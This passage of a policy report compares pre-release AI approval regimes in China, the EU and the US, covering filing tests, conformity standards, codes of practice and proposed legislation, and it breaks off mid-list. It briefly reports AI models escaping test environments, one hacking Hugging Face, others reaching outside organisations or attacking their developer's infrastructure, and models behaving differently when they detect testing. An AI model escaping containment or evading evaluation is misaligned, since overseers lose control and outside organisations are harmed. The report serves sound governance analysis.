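Pi and colleagues report that the CAC publishes the list in batches of Word documents. These give basic facts about each service, such as its name, owner and purpose, but no test results.

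Researchers disagree about whether this amounts to licensing. Bit Wise contrasts the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang, who says companies merely register their assessments, with the policy analyst Matt Sheehan, who says regulators withhold acceptance until a model satisfies them. The interviews support Sheehan's view, at least for public chatbots, since the CAC can test a model before launch and keep it offline.

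### What the standard tests

The standard first appeared as TC260-003, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), a technical document from TC260, the national committee on cybersecurity standards. The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China then published a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), which took effect on 1 November 2025. GB/T marks a recommended standard, but Pi and colleagues describe this one as the de facto benchmark for filing.

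Both versions list the same 31 risks in five groups:

- eight kinds of content that violate "socialist core values", including calls to overthrow the socialist system, damage to the national image, separatism, terrorism, pornography and false information
- nine kinds of discrimination, for example by ethnicity, gender or age
- five commercial violations, such as infringing intellectual property or disclosing trade secrets
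- seven violations of other people's rights, including defamation, breaches of privacy and harm to physical or mental health
- two failures of accuracy or reliability, which matter mainly in sensitive uses such as medicine and finance

A company may not train on a source if more than 5% of its content is illegal or "unhealthy", a category that covers the first four groups. After filtering the data, it takes samples to check the result. It also writes at least 2,000 questions designed to provoke bad answers, plus 500 that the model should refuse and 500 that it should answer. The 2025 standard has these tests and pass marks:

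| Test | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items for each type, such as text or images | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data | 98% acceptable |
| Answers to risky questions, checked by people | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
| Answers to risky questions, checked by software | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
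| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

The pass marks are the same as in 2024, when the 4,000 items could come from the training data as a whole. The 2025 version moved most of the figures into an annex "for reference", but kept the 90% mark for answers in the main text.

The last test stops a company from passing with a model that refuses every sensitive question. Its questions must cover China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects, so a chatbot has to give acceptable answers on these topics.

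A sample of 1,000 answers is large enough to give a fairly reliable result. If each of a model's answers has an 88% chance of being acceptable, the chance that at least 900 out of 1,000 are acceptable is only about 3%, so a model slightly below the standard will usually fail. However, the company writes the questions, and a model that fails on hard questions might pass on easier ones.

The 90% mark would also be far too low for the most dangerous abilities. It applies to the model's raw answers, before any filtering, and allows one in ten to contain a listed risk. A regulator might accept that rate for insulting or politically awkward answers, but not for working instructions for making a nerve agent.

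### How many services pass

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) had accepted 190 models by August 2024, according to Bit Wise. The total reached 988 services by the end of June 2026, according to Yicai's *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026). The latest count, in the CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), is 1,245 filed services and another 955 registered apps by 31 October. The CAC accepted 133 new services in September and October, or about two a day.

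Many of the applicants are small. By November 2025, 3,787 organisations had entries in the separate algorithm register, which covers the easier first step, and 76% of them had only one. Some local governments pay companies to file. Pi and colleagues cite Shenzhen, which offers up to 1 million yuan per registered algorithm.

Nobody outside the government knows how many applications fail, because the CAC publishes only the successful ones. One lawyer told Bit Wise that a company cannot really fail, since it can always change its model and try again, though some may keep trying for a long time. The Chinese news site 36kr estimated in May 2024 that developers had successfully filed only about 45% of the country's 305 models. The rest were not necessarily rejected, because research institutions had developed 60 of the 305 and may never have wanted to launch them.

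According to Pi and colleagues, a company that skips the process risks forced takedowns, fines and, in extreme cases, criminal liability for the people responsible. Some app stores have removed apps that did not comply and now ask for an algorithm register number before listing a new one. The interim measures also allow the authorities to block foreign services that break the rules.

This gives the CAC the kind of leverage the EU has over a candidate country. In terms of the external incentives model, the reward is access to a huge market within months, the conditions are fairly clear, and the threat of exclusion is credible.

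### Why approval does not slow releases much

The figures show that a country can require approval before launch and still have a crowded, fast-moving market. One reason is that companies do much of the checking themselves. The 2024 document required a company's legal representative and the managers responsible for safety and legality to sign an in-house assessment. A company could report that it did not meet a requirement, as long as it described what it had done and how it planned to comply later. The EU similarly accepted forecasts of compliance from the countries that joined in 2004, but the Commission had inspected those countries itself.

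The CAC may not have the capacity to do much more. A lawyer told Bit Wise that the CAC was struggling to keep up with the filings and was considering reserving the full procedure for high-risk models. Pi and colleagues also doubt that the authorities can fully verify the detailed documents they receive.

The other reason is that approval covers a family of models and isn't repeated for each version. ChinaTalk points out that DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models share a single entry, and that the register generally doesn't show version updates. DeepSeek first appeared on the algorithm register in June 2024, about seven months before R1 made it famous. The standard requires companies to reassess safety after important updates, but they do this in-house.

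Checking each model family only once suits a regulator mainly concerned with what chatbots say, because a company can reuse its keyword lists and filters in new versions. It works poorly for dangerous abilities, which can first appear in a new version. A regulator elsewhere that checked each family once to match China's speed of approval would miss later versions that had gained dangerous abilities, which are the ones it most needs to check.

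### Political content and dangerous capabilities

The standard is most detailed on political content and discrimination. Companies must write at least 50 test questions for each of the 17 risks in these two groups and at least 20 for each of the others. That makes at least 1,130 questions, of which 850 (75%) are about political content and discrimination. The lawyers Bit Wise interviewed agreed that officials also focus on content when they try out a model themselves.

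The EU had the opposite problem with the Copenhagen criteria, because the Commission could check economic rules precisely but had no detailed text on democracy. China's standard also shows how easily a government can use a safety review for other purposes. In *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington*, the commentator Carvao (2026) describes China's review as a blend of safety, industrial strategy and political control, and argues that the United States should limit its own pre-release testing to clearly defined high-risk capabilities.

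The standard has become less explicit about such capabilities. The 2024 document told companies to be cautious about AI that might deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself, and to pay attention to its possible use in writing malware or making biological or chemical weapons. It set no tests for any of these. The 2025 standard drops the passage but adds a requirement to inspect models regularly for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour.

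Chinese officials have addressed these risks in other documents. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) traces the concern to a safety framework issued under the CAC's guidance in September 2024. The framework said it could not rule out that a future AI might acquire resources, replicate itself and compete with humans for control. A 2025 version added "preventing loss of control" as a governance principle, but neither version sets a test that a model must pass in the filing process.

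In May 2026 the CAC and two other agencies issued guidelines on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence. Developers must improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour, and users should have the final say over an agent's decisions. It is unclear how far the filing rule applies to agents. *Boiling the Frog* (2026), a paper on testing agents for safety, treats agent services as overlapping with the generative services that must file. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that the Chinese regime does not cover agents. A public chatbot that can also act on a user's computer presumably has to file, but the standard's tests cover only its answers, not its actions.

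In August 2026 Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, escaped from a closed environment while the British AI Security Institute was testing it. A model could do this and still pass every test in the table.

China may add more tests. Its authorities have started building a safety benchmark for large models, according to *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026), though the concerns named there are data leaks and made-up answers. In November, reports described plans for standards covering AI from development to deployment, partly in response to the danger of losing control. AiSeek, which summarized those reports in *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), found no timetable. A general AI law has been on the government's legislative plan since 2023, but the legislature had not passed it by autumn 2026.

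The existing procedure would make it easier to add such tests. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) argues that China could extend its rules on assessment before release, monitoring and rapid response to more severe threats. This seems plausible, since companies already submit test results and officials already try out the models. But the CAC would need testers who know about cyberattacks and biology as well as censorship, and it would have to test important new versions separately.

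### Published weights

The interim measures regulate services and do not mention publishing a model's weights. They define a provider as anyone who offers generative AI services through programming interfaces "and other means", which leaves it unclear whether uploading weights for others to download counts.

The rules are clearer for those who then use the weights. AppInChina's *What is China’s AIGC Filing?*, a commercial guide, advises that a company running an open-weight model for the Chinese public, or modifying its weights, probably needs a full filing of its own. Users abroad don't have to file, so the Chinese system gives other countries little protection from Chinese open-weight models.

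The 2025 standard also covers models that run on a phone or other device. The provider must activate the service through official channels, include a module that screens answers, and send updates and security patches when the device is online. These rules depend on the provider keeping some control over the device, because someone who has downloaded the weights can run the model without the module and ignore the updates.

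Some Chinese developers have begun to limit what they publish. The state-run Global Times reports that DeepSeek adopted stricter safety requirements in late 2026 for releasing its most advanced models (Ma, 2026, *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters*). MiniMax restricted some abilities in the public version of its new M4 model and plans to offer them only to selected research institutions in China.

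MiniMax said that during training and evaluation M4 had broken modern encryption schemes, found serious flaws in widely used software and shown that it could attack the company's own infrastructure. The company discovered this while using the model internally, and the interim measures exempt internal use.

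## The EU AI Act: a conformity rule whose standards came late

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, requires companies to show that certain AI systems meet safety requirements before selling them. The Act relies on technical standards that Europe's standards bodies were supposed to finish by April 2025. They missed that deadline, and in July 2026 the EU postponed the requirements. The most capable general-purpose models come under separate rules, which took effect on time but do not require developers to get approval before release.

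### How EU product law works

Until the mid-1980s, the European Community tried to write the technical details of products into its directives. A single directive could take years because the member states had to agree unanimously. In 1985 the Community changed its method. The law now sets only "essential requirements", the results a product must achieve, and standards bodies work out the details.

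The EU's machinery regulation is a typical example. An annex lists health and safety requirements, and engineers write standards for meeting them. A manufacturer who follows a harmonised standard gains a "presumption of conformity" with those requirements, as Product Compliance Institute's *EU* (2025) explains. An inspector who thinks the machine is unsafe then has to show why. The manufacturer can instead meet the requirements in some other way, but then has to prove that it works.

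A European standard gains this legal effect only when the European Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal. The Commission first checks whether the standard accurately reflects the law, according to its *General FAQ* on the AI Act.

This method lets legislators decide how safe a product must be and leaves the measuring to engineers. It works best when engineers already agree on how to measure the danger, as they mostly do for saws and lifts.

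### High-risk systems before sale

The AI Act applies the same method to "high-risk" systems. These are either part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, or stand-alone systems for uses that the Act lists, including hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. Both kinds must meet requirements on risk management, data, documentation, logging, information for users, human oversight, accuracy and security.

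Before a company can sell software for ranking job applicants, it must prepare a technical file, check the software against the Act's requirements, sign a declaration of conformity, attach the CE mark and enter the system in an EU database. No official has to approve any of this, whereas a country applying to join the EU cannot certify its own courts. The Act requires an outside assessor only in some cases, such as certain biometric systems whose makers have not fully applied harmonised standards.

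The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the July 2026 law amending the Act, makes the Commission responsible for the outside assessment that some AI systems need before sale. This applies to systems supervised by the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the Act on general-purpose models.

### Why the standards were late

The Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for ten kinds of standard in May 2023, more than a year before the Act became law. Their joint committee therefore began drafting standards for a text that legislators were still changing. It also had to cover harm to fundamental rights, which standards for machines rarely address, and get experts from many countries to agree.

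In October 2025, six months after the original deadline, CEN and CENELEC adopted "an exceptional package of measures" to speed up the standards (*Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). One of the measures allowed a standard to be published without the usual second vote if the national standards bodies approved the draft in the first.

A month later the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, which would delay the high-risk duties until the standards were ready, or until December 2027 at the latest for stand-alone systems. Parliament and Council reached a political agreement on 7 May 2026, according to itcko's *EU AI Omnibus* (2026), and chose fixed dates instead:

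| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems, for example in hiring, education or policing | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The amending law cites the late standards as a main reason for postponing the duties, along with member states' delays in setting up enforcement authorities. The duties could legally have started without standards, because companies can comply with the Act's wording directly. But each company would have had to guess what "appropriate" accuracy or oversight meant, and the legislators expected that to raise costs too much.

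The standards bodies have finished the first standard, and others are still drafts:

| Subject | Standard | Latest step |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | Adopted in July 2026, cited in the Official Journal in October 2026 |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Draft sent to national bodies for comment in May 2026 |
| Logging | prEN 18229-1 | Draft sent for comment in May 2026, publication forecast for 30 May 2027 |

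The Commission's request also covers data quality, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity and conformity assessment.

The new dates leave little room for further delay. According to Digital Policy Alert (2026), EN 18286 was adopted on 12 July and took legal effect on 14 October, about three months later. If the logging standard appears on its forecast date and takes as long to take legal effect, companies will have it by the start of September 2027, three months before they must comply.

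Companies also have a reason to sell early, because they can then avoid the conformity assessment. The duties do not apply to a stand-alone system already on the market on 2 December 2027, unless its maker later changes the design significantly.

The EU made Lithuania, Slovakia and Bulgaria close Soviet-designed reactors even though it had no common standard for reactor safety, but it would not hold AI companies to requirements already in law until engineers had written the detailed standards. The risks differ, and so does the EU's bargaining position. The three countries were outsiders asking to join, while many of the companies waiting for AI standards already sell and employ people in the single market.

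### The duties for frontier models

A chatbot is not normally a high-risk system under the Act. Frontier models come under a separate chapter on general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks. The Omnibus did not change the AI Office's powers over the developers of these models, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* points out.

The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if training it took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token (a short piece of text) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, would therefore need about 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^24 operations, just below the threshold. Doubling the number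 of parameters would raise the total to about 1.8 × 10^25, well above it.

The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. It must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Act says little about how. Those details are in the Code of Practice of July 2025, whose chapter on safety and security comes from independent experts whom the Commission had appointed nine months earlier. A company that signs Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, promises to do the following:

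1. **Write a safety framework.** It sets out how the company will assess and reduce risks, and must exist within four weeks of the notice to the Commission. The company reviews it at least once a year.
2. **Examine four dangers.** They are help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, loss of control over the model, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation of people.
3. **Define risk tiers.** A tier describes a level of capability, such as being able to guide a novice through making a known biological weapon. Tiers must be measurable, and at least one must lie beyond what the model can do.
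4. **Bring in outside evaluators.** They test the model in addition to the company's own staff. The company can skip this if the model is demonstrably as safe as one already assessed, or if it has searched for qualified evaluators and found none.
5. **Decide whether to go ahead.** If the risks are not acceptable, with a margin for error, the company must hold the model back, restrict it or add protections until they are.
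6. **Send a model report to the AI Office.** The report describes the model, its risks and the reasons for thinking them acceptable. It is due by the time of release, but the company can deliver the full version up to 15 working days later if it provides an interim one.
7. **Report what goes wrong.** The law firm BCLP notes that the company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

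The Code requires much more than most companies had promised before, but it lets them set their own pass marks. Two developers can set different thresholds for cyberattack risk and both comply, provided each can defend its choice to the AI Office.

### Who signed

By August 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral had signed the whole Code. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign any of it. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. No major Chinese developer was among the first signatories.

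A company that refuses to sign the Code must still meet the same legal duties and show how it does so, and the Commission has warned that it may need to ask non-signatories for more information. Signing does not guarantee compliance. Under the amending law of 2026, codes of practice "do not grant a presumption of conformity", though developers may rely on one that the Commission has found adequate. The Code is therefore weaker than a harmonised standard. The Act also allows harmonised standards for general-purpose models, and developers can use the Code to show compliance until one exists.

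### Permission or a duty to report

A developer does not need the Commission's permission to release a frontier model in the EU. The AI Office receives the model report but does not approve it, and the developer does not have to wait for a reply. The release is lawful unless the developer has broken a duty, and the Commission is responsible for finding any breach and acting on it. In China, by contrast, the regulator can keep a chatbot offline by withholding a filing number.

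Stan (2026) writes in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models before release. But this power does not create a test that every model must pass.

Still, the Act requires more than documentation. A developer that accurately described a grave risk but did nothing about it would break the law. Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand information, get access to models, order corrective measures and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said in September that in extreme cases the office could also "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

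A recall could work for a model available only as a service, but not for an open-weight model that people had already downloaded.

### The first months of enforcement

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. The lawyer Mätzler says in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about the duties that apply only to them. The commissioner for technology, Henna Virkkunen, later said that the requests covered security, outside evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models.

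In the summer an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. The Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). On 9 October the Commission also called a special meeting of its panel of independent scientists to discuss models escaping control.

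In early December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies and could open them that month or in January. The Commission said only that it was assessing their replies, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

The Act may not cover the two incidents, because it exempts research and both took place during tests. Bloomberg's sources thought the Commission could treat them as a failure to assess risks during internal research, but lawyers have questioned whether the Act reaches that far. If it doesn't, the EU could fine a developer for a poor report on a model it sells, but not for a test in which a model broke into another company's computers.

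Staffing may be a further limit. A report by the organisation Pour Demain, cited in Lawfare, found the AI Office's planned budget and staff inadequate and recommended having at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

### Other candidates for an AI acquis

A government that wanted to require conformity before release could look beyond the EU for its standards. The best-known international one is ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023. It describes a management system for AI, under which a company must adopt a policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks and effects on people, audit itself and correct the problems it finds. An outside auditor can certify this system, and Anthropic obtained a certificate in January 2025.

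The certificate confirms that the company has these procedures and follows them. It sets no limit on a model's capabilities, so a certified company could still release a dangerous model. ISO/IEC 42001 did not fully suit the AI Act either. The Commission's Joint Research Centre pointed out in 2024 that international standards on AI risk tended to address risks to an organisation's objectives, whereas the Act protects people's health, safety and rights. That is partly why CEN and CENELEC wrote EN 18286. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a standard for providers of AI systems in any sector.

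In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. It divides the work into four functions (govern, map, measure and manage), and a 2024 supplement suggests more than 200 actions for generative AI. The framework is voluntary and states that it "does not prescribe risk tolerance", so two companies could follow every step and reach opposite decisions about the same model.

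Developers' own safety frameworks come closer to rules about models. A developer typically names a dangerous capability, describes the level at which it becomes serious and promises stronger protections beyond that level. A 2025 California law requires large developers to publish such a framework but lets them choose and change the thresholds. Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

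| Document | What it regulates | Common pass mark for models |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | How a company manages quality | None |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | How a company manages AI | None |
| NIST framework | How a company handles risk | None |
| EU Code of Practice | How a company assesses each model and decides on release | None, each company sets measurable tiers |
| Developers' frameworks | Which capabilities need stronger protections | None, each company sets its own thresholds |
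| China's GB/T 45654-2025 | Training data and a model's answers | Yes, for example 90% acceptable answers |

Only the Chinese standard has numerical pass marks that apply to everyone, and it has no test for help with weapons or for loss of control. The other documents mostly regulate the company. That has some value, as the candidate countries' specialised EU offices suggest, but the EU could also check those offices' work against the acquis. No comparable text specifies which capabilities a frontier model may have.

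### Whether the field is ready

Those who want binding standards now can point to the Code. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called its safety chapter the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models, and thought it might influence standards worldwide. Most of the leading Western developers signed it, so they presumably consider its demands feasible. The incidents of 2026 make the case for binding standards more urgent. In *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), Hamish Hobbs of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience called current safeguards "entirely inadequate".

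Sceptics argue that nobody yet knows how to measure what matters most. A model may show no dangerous knowledge in a test because the testers asked badly, and a user may later draw it out with better questions. Some models can detect that they are being tested and may behave differently as a result. Researchers also have no agreed way to turn a test score into a probability of real harm. A regulator that set a pass mark anyway might block harmless models or approve dangerous ones.

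A perfect test score doesn't rule out rare failures. If a model passes 1,000 independent tests, the tester can be fairly confident only that its true failure rate is below 0.3%, because a model with that rate would pass them all about 5% of the time (0.997 to the power of 1,000). If users made a million similar requests a day, the model could fail up to 3,000 times daily.

Standards also become outdated quickly in this field. Nearly three and a half years passed between the Commission's request and the citation of the first harmonised standard, and the request came only six months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT. The 10^25 threshold has aged too. When legislators agreed on it in December 2023, very few models were thought to exceed it, but by mid-2025 the research group Epoch AI had counted more than 30. The threshold can also miss models with the same abilities as those above it, because developers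 keep finding ways to achieve those abilities with less computation.

The sceptics have the stronger case against general pass marks for a "safe" model. Their objections are weaker against duties that do not depend on a test score, such as giving outside evaluators access, protecting the weights from theft or reporting an escape within days. Anyone can check whether a company has done these things, and the duties do not become obsolete when a new model appears. A government could make them conditions of release now. It could also add tests for one or two dangers, such as help with biological weapons, where even an imperfect test is probably better than leaving each developer to choose its own.

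Such tests would need frequent revision, and the formal standards process is too slow for that. A code that experts wrote in nine months is a better template, and the law could require officials to update it every year. But developers would have less certainty. A company that started training a model in January might not know which tests it would face at release in December, whereas Polish officials could read most of the rules their country had to meet years before it joined the EU.

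## The United States: from voluntary testing to proposals for blocking releases

No federal law in the United States requires developers to test a model before releasing it. Three states make developers publish safety plans and report incidents, and in 2026 the federal government added several voluntary arrangements. People in Congress and the industry have since proposed ways to block a dangerous release, but they disagree about who should make that decision, and few have settled what happens if the tests run late.

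### Three state laws

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. A frontier developer with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and must publish a report on each new frontier model by the time of release. It has 15 days to tell the state's emergency office about a critical safety incident, or 24 hours to alert the authorities if lives are in imminent danger. It also sends the office regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally. A violation can cost up to $1 million.

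*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, explains the reasoning behind the law. The companies have most of the expertise, so they design the safety measures and disclose the evidence, and the state checks their claims. This evidence should later help lawmakers write better rules.

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, follows California's law closely but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. It also creates an oversight office within the state's financial regulator. The version the legislature first passed would have barred developers from releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but lawmakers dropped that ban in a deal with the governor. Illinois has since enacted a similar law, SB 315. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, finds that all three states' laws include transparency,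 safety frameworks and incident reports.

None of the three laws lets an official block a release. A developer that has published the required documents can launch its model the same day, even if the documents describe a serious danger. AEI argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. That is a reasonable response to the difficulty of setting pass marks, but it still lets the developer decide whether to release.

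### The 10^26 threshold

California's law applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. In December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than 10^26 operations. Most of Anthropic's models from that year may therefore fall outside California's definition of a frontier model. Anthropic publishes safety reports on its smaller models, though this law doesn't require it to.

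Like the EU's threshold, California's will miss more models as training becomes more efficient. Suppose a dangerous ability takes 2 × 10^26 operations to produce this year, and the amount needed falls by two-thirds each year. Next year a developer could produce it with about 7 × 10^25, and the law would not cover the model. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year from 2027, but only the legislature can change them.

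Lawmakers could instead define the frontier by how much a company spends, which would fit Ball and Ramakrishnan's argument for regulating developers rather than models. They could also define it by testing what models can do. Tests would catch a capable model however little its developer spent on training it, but someone would have to run them before anyone knew whether the law applied.

### Federal testing without an obligation

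CAISI, the Commerce Department body that tests frontier models, signed its first testing agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024, when it was still called the US AI Safety Institute. More agreements followed in May 2026. The agreements let government staff examine a model before its public release, but they are voluntary. Sexton (2026) points out in *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, that a developer can withdraw at any time.

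President Trump expanded voluntary testing on 2 June with an executive order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order requires agencies to design a classified test of models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers of these models can then give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The period was 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

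By its own terms, the order also does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". It therefore lets the government learn about a model and prepare defences, but a developer that shares its model does not have to pass any test.

The administration kept the resulting framework confidential. On 9 September a coalition wrote to ask the president to publish it, and the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation released the letter (ARI, 2026). Unlike the acquis, the test itself is classified, so developers cannot read it in advance.

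The government could still stop a model after the June order. On 12 June, ten days later, it issued an export control directive that effectively suspended worldwide access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. According to Sexton, another company had found a way around the model's safeguards and alerted officials who had not taken part in earlier safety evaluations. The government later lifted the restrictions without explaining what had made the model safe. Sexton adds that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar abilities but faced no such directive, and that Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Department of War.

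Neither the directive nor the EU's demand for the reactor closures was based on a written safety standard. But the EU had consulted experienced nuclear regulators, whereas Sexton found no systematic evaluation behind the American directive. A developer in Anthropic's position could not tell what it had to fix to satisfy such a directive, and its competitors could not tell whether they would receive a similar one.

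### The White House accord

Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with the president on 29 September. It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. It set no dates, so the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on some in December, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

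By 31 December 2026, each company is to form a team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum standards for those controls. It should also aim to have an independent committee of its board meet by then to review compliance.

Each company therefore hires its auditor a month before its minimum standards are due. The standards are also internal, so each of the six companies may adopt different ones. EU candidates, by contrast, neither write their own acquis nor hire someone to check their compliance with it. The accord also sets no deadline for the auditors to finish and doesn't require a company to delay a release until they do.

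The accord could still help, because a company with a safety team, an auditor and a board committee has people who can object to a release. Similarly, the countries that joined the EU in 2004 had specialised EU offices, which may have kept them complying after they joined. The White House was also considering whether to give the commitments legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

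### A standards body modelled on Wall Street's

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a US watchdog that would screen the most advanced models and could coordinate a slowdown across the industry, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). His essay *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* gives the full plan. The industry would provide most of the watchdog's money, and independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers would sit on the board.

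The body would choose a set of benchmarks, and any model that scored above certain levels would count as a frontier model. At first, developers would voluntarily share these models with the body up to 30 days before release. Working with federal agencies and the national laboratories, it would test whether the models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons and whether they showed signs of deception. It would update the tests perhaps every three months. Once the process had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass the tests before its developer could deploy it in the US. The rule could also apply to foreign and open-weight models. Models below the frontier would be exempt.

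Starting with voluntary tests addresses the main objection to setting pass marks now, because it gives testers time to learn before their results become binding. But Hassabis does not define "effective and robust" or say who would decide when the tests meet that standard. A company that preferred the voluntary stage could keep finding faults in the tests to prolong it.

Hassabis cites the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) as a model. FINRA is a private, non-profit organisation that regulates American brokerages under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency. With few exceptions, a firm that wants to trade securities for the public must join FINRA before it opens for business, so admission works much like accession to the EU.

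FINRA's Rule 1014 lists fourteen standards for admission. An applicant must show, among other things, that it has:

- the necessary licences and registrations for the firm and its staff
- enough capital, with a margin above the legal minimum
- a system for supervising its employees
- adequate records, financial controls and communications
- arrangements with banks and with the firms that settle trades

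The applicant must also be "capable of complying" with securities law and FINRA's own rules. This is close to the 1993 Copenhagen legal criterion, the "ability to take on the obligations of membership". FINRA examines the firm's documents and interviews its managers, then admits the firm, admits it with restrictions on its business, or refuses it. A refused applicant can appeal within FINRA and then to the SEC.

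The rule also limits how long FINRA's staff can delay. If they have not decided within 180 days, the applicant can ask FINRA's board to step in. Within a week, the board must tell the staff either to decide at once or to give a good reason for needing more time. The board can extend the deadline by up to 90 days. The firm cannot start business while it waits.

FINRA requires a member brokerage to get new approval before making a material change to its business, such as starting to underwrite new shares. A similar rule for AI would require a new check when a developer's next model gained an important new ability. China, which approves whole model families, does not require this.

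The resemblance between FINRA and Hassabis's body is limited, because FINRA admits firms and does not approve each trade, whereas Hassabis's body would approve models. It would only encourage developers to protect their computer systems, vet key staff and spend enough on safety research, though these standards are the closest to FINRA's admission requirements. A company can meet them before anyone knows how to measure dangerous abilities. A body closer to FINRA would make the company-level standards compulsory first and add compulsory model tests later.

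FINRA could also draw on decades of securities law when it took its present form in 2007. It has more than 3,000 member firms, so it does not depend on any one of them for its budget. An AI body might get most of its money from half a dozen companies that are each waiting for its decisions.

In 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel a brokerage before the SEC had a chance to review the decision, because a private body may not exercise such power without government oversight. Refusing a model is different from expelling a member, but an AI standards body would probably also need a government agency to oversee its refusals.

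### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), or H.R. 9925, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July. The bill would apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. It would place the heaviest duties on those that, over three years, had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on developing AI.

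A new under secretary in the Commerce Department would have 180 days to write minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks. The department would also license private "independent verification organizations" to judge whether the largest developers' precautions are good enough. An applicant for a licence would have to show its independence from the industry and propose its own tests and methods. The checks would then work as follows:

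1. The developer hires a licensed verifier and gives it access to staff, systems and unredacted records. The assessment covers internal use as well as released models.
2. The verifier reports to the department and the developer at least every six months.
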